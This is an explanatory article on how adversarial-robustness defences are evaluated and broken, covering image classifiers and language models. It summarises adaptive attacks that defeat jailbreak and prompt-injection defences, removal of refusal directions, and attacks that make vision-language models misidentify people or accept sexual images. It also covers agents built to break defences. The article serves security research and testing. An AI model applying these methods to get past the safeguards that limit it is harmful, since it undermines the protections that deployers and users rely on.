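Suppose a picture of a cat has a certified radius of 0.5, and the attack produces a version labelled "dog" with a certified radius of 0.6. Both certificates are correct. They imply that the two pictures are at least 1.1 apart, since an image within both radii would need both labels. But a user who receives only the second picture sees "dog" with a strong certificate and has no original to compare it with.

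The attack lies outside the threat model, as norm-switching attacks do, but it fits a broader definition that *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) gives alongside the usual one. The broader definition replaces the norm limit with the set of images that people would accept as clean. A certificate for that set would need a mathematical description of what people accept, and none exists. It is therefore a mistake to treat a certificate as a sign that an input is trustworthy, even when the proof is correct.

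### Computation and reach

Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass for each batch of images, single-step adversarial training needs two, and seven-step adversarial training needs eight. The leading CIFAR-10 network also used 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times as many as the original training set. Smoothing adds less computation to training but more to each prediction, which may take 100,000 passes for a large certificate.

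Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Commercial systems that answer questions about pictures are still easy to mislead. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image encoders and gave the resulting pictures to models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without needing those models' weights. They made hundreds of attempts to get six such models to misidentify people or accept sexual images, with success rates from 22% to 100% depending on the model and the task. These results aren't evidence against adversarial training, since nothing indicates that the developers had used it on those systems.

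## What the cases share, and how to test a new defence

In most of the broken defences, training could lower its objective without making the model answer correctly after every permitted change to the input. The table lists what each objective rewarded, what weakness it left, and whether the attack that exploited that weakness stayed within the defence's claimed threat model.

| Defence | What the objective rewarded | What it left open | Did the attack keep the claimed threat model? |
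|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | matching another network's probabilities on clean images | nearby adversarial examples that a zero gradient hides | yes |
| Adversarial logit pairing | similar logits for an image and its attacked copy | changes that a short attack misses | yes |
| TRADES with a low β | right answers on clean images and stable outputs around them | a loss surface that misleads gradient-based attacks | yes |
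| ℓ∞ adversarial training | right answers on the worst ℓ∞ changes found | large changes to a few pixels | no |
| Robust training with a large ε | one answer throughout the ball | images in the ball that show another class | yes on size, but it disputed the correct label |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | features of clean images close to their class centre | how far a small change moves the features | yes |
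| Ensemble diversity | networks that disagree about the wrong classes on clean images | how the networks respond to changed images | yes |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | detectors that reject attacked images of other classes | changes that fool the classifier and the matching detector together | yes |
| Dummy classes | moving attacked images into the true class's dummy | changes towards other real classes | yes, if the attacker may know the decision rule |
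| Latent adversarial training | right outputs under limited changes to activations | refusal that depends on very few directions | no |
| Circuit breakers | unfamiliar activations on harmful training texts | harmful answers that come from other activations | yes |
| Fine-tuning defences | safety near the released weights or after a simulated attack | longer or different fine-tuning | yes for fine-tuning, no for removing the refusal direction |
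| Randomised smoothing | right answers on noisy images | large, smooth changes | no |

### Three kinds of break

A robustness claim specifies a set S of permitted changes, a decision rule D that turns an input into an answer, and a share r of the test inputs. The claim is true if, for at least a share r of the test inputs x, D(x + δ) is the correct answer y for every change δ in S. Attackers have challenged such claims in three ways.

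One way to break a defence is to search better: the attacker keeps S and D but finds harmful changes that the original test missed. Logit pairing failed under the same kind of attack with more steps. The attack on distillation used a new loss, but it still had to produce a wrong answer by changing few pixels.

Another is a corrected goal. In two cases, the original test searched for something other than an error by D, so more computation would not have fixed it. The designers of the Fourier defence attacked its classifier without the cleaning step, and AutoAttack counted an attack as successful when it moved an image into that image's own dummy class.

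The attacker's remaining option is to make a change outside S, which the claim does not cover. Norm-switching attacks, the Shadow Attack and the removal of a refusal direction all do this.

An attack with a better search or a corrected goal refutes the claim by showing that D is wrong on more inputs than r allows. An attack outside the claim's conditions does not refute it, although it may matter more to people who use the defence.

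Two cases are less clear. The digits changed so that people read them as different digits disprove a claim that the network correctly identifies what an image shows, but not a claim that it predicts the original label. For dummy classes, the answer depends on whether the attacker is allowed to know D.

AutoAttack lowered the reported robustness of nearly every model that Croce and Hein re-tested. Any drop shows that the reported figure was too high, but it makes more sense to call a defence "broken" only if most of its reported robustness came from a poor test.

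### Why the cycle repeats

The title of Nasr and colleagues' study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, gives one reason defences keep being broken. A test with a fixed list of attacks reverses that order, because the defender can prepare for attacks that have already been chosen. Suppose a defender can train against attack A or attack B but not both, and that training stops one attack completely and leaves the other fully effective. If the test uses a published attack, say A, the defender trains against A and reports an attack success rate of 0%. After release, the attacker examines the defence, chooses B and succeeds every time.

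In this game, a defender who picks at random and keeps the choice secret stops half the attacks, but only until the attacker learns it.

Moving second gives an attacker an advantage over defences that were not trained against strong responses, but the attacker does not always win. In the min-max problem behind adversarial training, the inner attack also responds to the current weights, and networks trained this way have kept most of their measured robustness.

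A second cause is that training fits the model to the attacks it includes. From language-model defences trained on attack examples, Nasr and colleagues conclude that training gives meaningful robustness only if it optimises the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there. The image cases suggest that even this is not enough. Logit pairing, dummy classes and k-winners-take-all with adversarial training all had an attack inside the loop, but it was too short, aimed at the wrong place or followed useless gradients. This explanation doesn't apply to distillation, the Max-Mahalanobis loss or ensemble diversity, whose objectives contained no attack.

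The third cause is that people read too much into a failed attack. Suppose 80 of 100 new defences are weak. If a test exposes half of the weak ones, 40 weak and 20 strong defences pass, so two thirds of those that pass are weak. If it exposes 95% of the weak ones, only 4 weak defences pass alongside the 20 strong ones. A failed attack therefore means little until we know how often the same attack succeeds against weak defences.

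A recent example concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an email. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that adapts the hidden instructions to the defence. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for language-model agents, mentions in an appendix that *AutoDojo* did little better than the original attacks on one model, and therefore leaves that result out of its adaptive tests. It adds that the finding applies only to that combination of attack and model. *AutoDojo*'s poor result may mean only that the attack was weak in this setting.

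### Do failures only look common?

One objection is that attackers publish their successes. Someone who spends a month trying and failing to break a defence usually doesn't publish a paper about it, so the literature would look much as it does even if most defences were sound.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics do not usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen defences at once. This custom hides failures, because a weak defence that nobody finds interesting never gets its own refutation.

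Samples chosen before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence, but their results differ. Athalye and colleagues took every eligible defence from one conference and broke seven of the nine at least partly. Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen defences they hand-picked. Croce and Hein's automatic re-test had milder results, with robust accuracy falling by more than ten points for about a third of the models.

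So the objection weakens any claim that nearly all defences fail, but it doesn't make the typical reported figure reliable. Even in the sample with the mildest results, most figures were too high.

Attackers also have incentives. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke a jailbreak defence with a reported attack success rate of zero in some settings, and proposed a replacement. So far, only they have tested the replacement against adaptive attacks.

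### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had used a fixed list of known attacks, or a general-purpose attack that had a small budget and was not adapted to the defence.

They organised their own attacks as a loop that proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the most promising and updates the next proposals. They ran this loop with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the variations, and human attackers in an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence they chose the method they expected to work best, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure these had not merely fooled the scoring system.

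| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attack examples | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
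| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | the attacker's task ran at over 80% accuracy |

On a fixed benchmark, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The result for circuit breakers also shows that prompts alone can break them, which the earlier embedding attacks had left open.

MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares the two sets of actions. It relies on the attacker not knowing what the second run contains. The search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge, so secrecy lowered the success rate by at most about 19 percentage points. Data Sentinel's detector was trained with a min-max objective and still failed, which is some evidence against the view that optimising attacks inside the training loop is what matters.

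People were the strongest attackers. On a subset of scenarios, the automatic search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, since one success among hundreds of people was enough for a scenario to count.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed and the team wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A filter that determined attackers can evade may still stop careless ones, so Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one part of a larger system.

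### How the limit changes the ranking

Comparing image classifiers at a single value of ε can be misleading, even with a strong attack. Suppose network A misclassifies three of ten images without any attack and withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 0.6 on the other seven. Network B withstands changes of up to 0.3 on five images and up to 1.2 on the other five. At ε = 0.2, B's accuracy under attack is 100% and A's is 70%. A leads by 70% to 50% at 0.5, and B leads by 50% to 0% at 1.

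Scionis and colleagues looked for such reversals by running AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models changed by at least two. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a network trained against three norms had 58.9% robust accuracy, compared with 70.3% for an ℓ∞-trained network, but the first network had the higher robust accuracy at larger limits.

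Some of this movement is unsurprising. Near ε = 0, the ranking reflects only clean accuracy, and at very large limits it depends on small differences between networks that attacks almost always fool. Under ℓ∞, only one pair swapped places beyond the usual limit, so the standard ℓ∞ ranking is less arbitrary than one might think from the figure of 17.

The Defense Optimality Index is a proposed alternative to comparing networks at a single ε. It is the area under a network's curve of robust accuracy against ε, divided by the area for an imaginary best defence. For each image, this imaginary defence takes the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieved. The network that ranked first under ℓ∞ came fourteenth of 20 under ℓ1.

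The index does not require choosing an ε, but it depends on which other networks are in the comparison. It also rewards resistance to very large changes, including some that may alter what an image shows. The full curve is more informative than either number.

### Can agents do the attacking?

Few people understand a defence well enough to design an adaptive attack against it. AutoAdvExBench measures how well language-model agents can do this work instead. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described distinct image defences with public code. Most of that code would not run even after a few hours of effort. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 tidy ones from a self-study course.

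They gave the agent the task in four stages. The best agent in the first version, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 real implementations:

| Stage | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence and obtain class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful attack with many steps | 11 |

In half of its 40 failures, the agent never got a working copy of the defence to attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library. These failures are evidence of messy code, not of robustness. When gradients pointed in useless directions, the agent never worked out how to repair them, which is the part of an attack that usually takes expertise.

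The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy, regardless of the robustness claimed for it. This standard is rough, because Mądry's CIFAR-10 network keeps only slightly more than half, and a similar network with a slightly lower but accurately reported figure would count as broken. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating a successful attack as a definitive break, because they simplified some defences.

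The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, reported a best success rate of 21% on the real implementations. In the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 reached 30% and several agents combined reached 37%. The combined agents reached 87% on the tidy implementations. These models are now all well behind the best available, so the percentages are probably out of date.

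Later work on language models reaches similar conclusions. *Claudini* (2026) reports that research agents improved on more than 30 existing attack methods, and argues that withstanding such agents should now be the minimum for a credible defence claim. *AutoDojo* tested ten prompt-injection defences on five models, without access to the models' weights. It found that fixed benchmarks often overestimated the defences, and that many of the defences either were insecure or made the model much less useful.

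Agents make a thorough first attack cheaper. In the first version of AutoAdvExBench, an attempt cost between about 50 cents and four dollars per defence.

### A test procedure

The following procedure addresses the faults that have come up most often. The order of the steps matters because a large budget is wasted on an attack with the wrong goal.

1. **State the claim.** Write down what the attacker knows, which changes are permitted, how the defence reaches its answer and what accuracy it should keep. Without this, nobody can tell a refutation from a step outside the claim, and the defender can dismiss any attack afterwards. The claim should also include the result for ordinary adversarial training on the same network, since some defences lowered it.

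2. **Attack the full decision rule.** Run the attack through every step between the raw input and the final answer, including filters, random choices and any conversion of the output. Count a success only if the final answer is wrong. Then check that a higher attack loss really means a more successful attack. A few invented outputs worked out by hand, like those in the cat-and-dog examples, are enough to reveal some inconsistent losses. Try every wrong class as a target, not just one.

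3. **Raise the budget until results level off.** Use more steps, more starting points and more attempts, and report the whole series. If accuracy is still falling at the largest budget, the last figure is just the point where the tester stopped. When results do level off, that particular attack has probably found what it can. A different attack may still do better, as happened with the Max-Mahalanobis loss.

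4. **Add a gradient-free attack.** If it does better than the gradient-based attack, the gradients are probably masked, and the tester should repair the gradient-based attack and run it again. Since some defences defeat gradient-free attacks too, adversarial examples made on a different network are a useful extra check.

5. **Vary ε and the norm.** If accuracy doesn't fall to zero as ε grows, the attack is faulty. The curve also reveals whether the defenders tuned the defence to one limit, and results under other norms tell users how much the claim leaves out.

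6. **Invite outsiders.** Publish the code, the weights and a list of the attacks that failed. The defenders know their system best, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time attacking it by hand, but they also have reasons to stop early. Outsiders bring ideas that the defenders did not have. They can only do so if the code runs, which rules out most of the image defences that AutoAdvExBench considered.

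For language models, the number of attempts can matter as much as the number of steps. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attempt against that model succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of 100 would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. Some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others, so one can't calculate the risk of repeated attempts from the success rate of a single attempt.

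Newer models differ widely on this measure. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Against Claude Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, much lower than for most rivals under the same test. These figures don't measure what a longer or better adapted attack would achieve.

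Testers can also save computation, because further attacks never raise measured robustness. If a new defence's curve after an attack with few queries is already below an older defence's curve after an attack with many, more queries to the new defence cannot reverse the order. Testers can use this shortcut only to reject a defence, not to approve one. Scionis and colleagues used it to reject one network after 4,000 queries per image instead of 12,000.

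### Why language-model claims are harder to test

The procedure assumes that a tester can recognise a successful attack and say which attacks count. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models make both much harder. An image has a correct label, whereas people disagree about whether an answer is harmful. There is usually no equivalent of the ε-ball either, since any text might serve as an attack. Some texts clearly shouldn't count, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage that the user has supplied, but no general rule separates them from the rest.

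Testers often use another language model to judge the answers. Such a judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and an attack can fool it along with the model being tested. Rando and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, which arises when a defence filters answers with the same judge that later scores it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge detects 80 of them. The filter blocks those 80 and lets the other 20 through. When the judge then scores the defence, it finds no harmful answers, although 2% of the original answers were harmful and not blocked.

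The sanity check of removing the size limit also works poorly for language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that automatic attacks on these models usually have no size limit and still fail on some undefended models, because searching through text is hard. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the search was poor. The success of the human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' competition supports this reading.

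Repeating a test can also be impossible, because companies update their models without announcing every change. A later team may be testing a different system under the same name.

Not everyone agrees that the newer problems are worse. Rando and colleagues mention the view that preventing jailbreaks could be simpler than classifying images robustly, because a model has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must still give each label when it is correct. Others think it is reasonable to study real systems even if the measurements are rough, and to accept defences that only lower the probability of harm.

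Some attacks are also easier to evaluate than others. For a prompt injection, a tester can often check whether the model sent the forbidden email or printed a particular phrase, without having to judge harm. This fits the main recommendation in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs*, which is to study narrower problems with measurable goals on openly available models, and to score different harms separately. A combined score can mark a model down for reproducing copyrighted text even if its developers never trained it to refuse such requests. Rando and colleagues would still use rougher tests to show that a deployed system can cause real harm, but would use well-defined problems to measure whether defences are improving.
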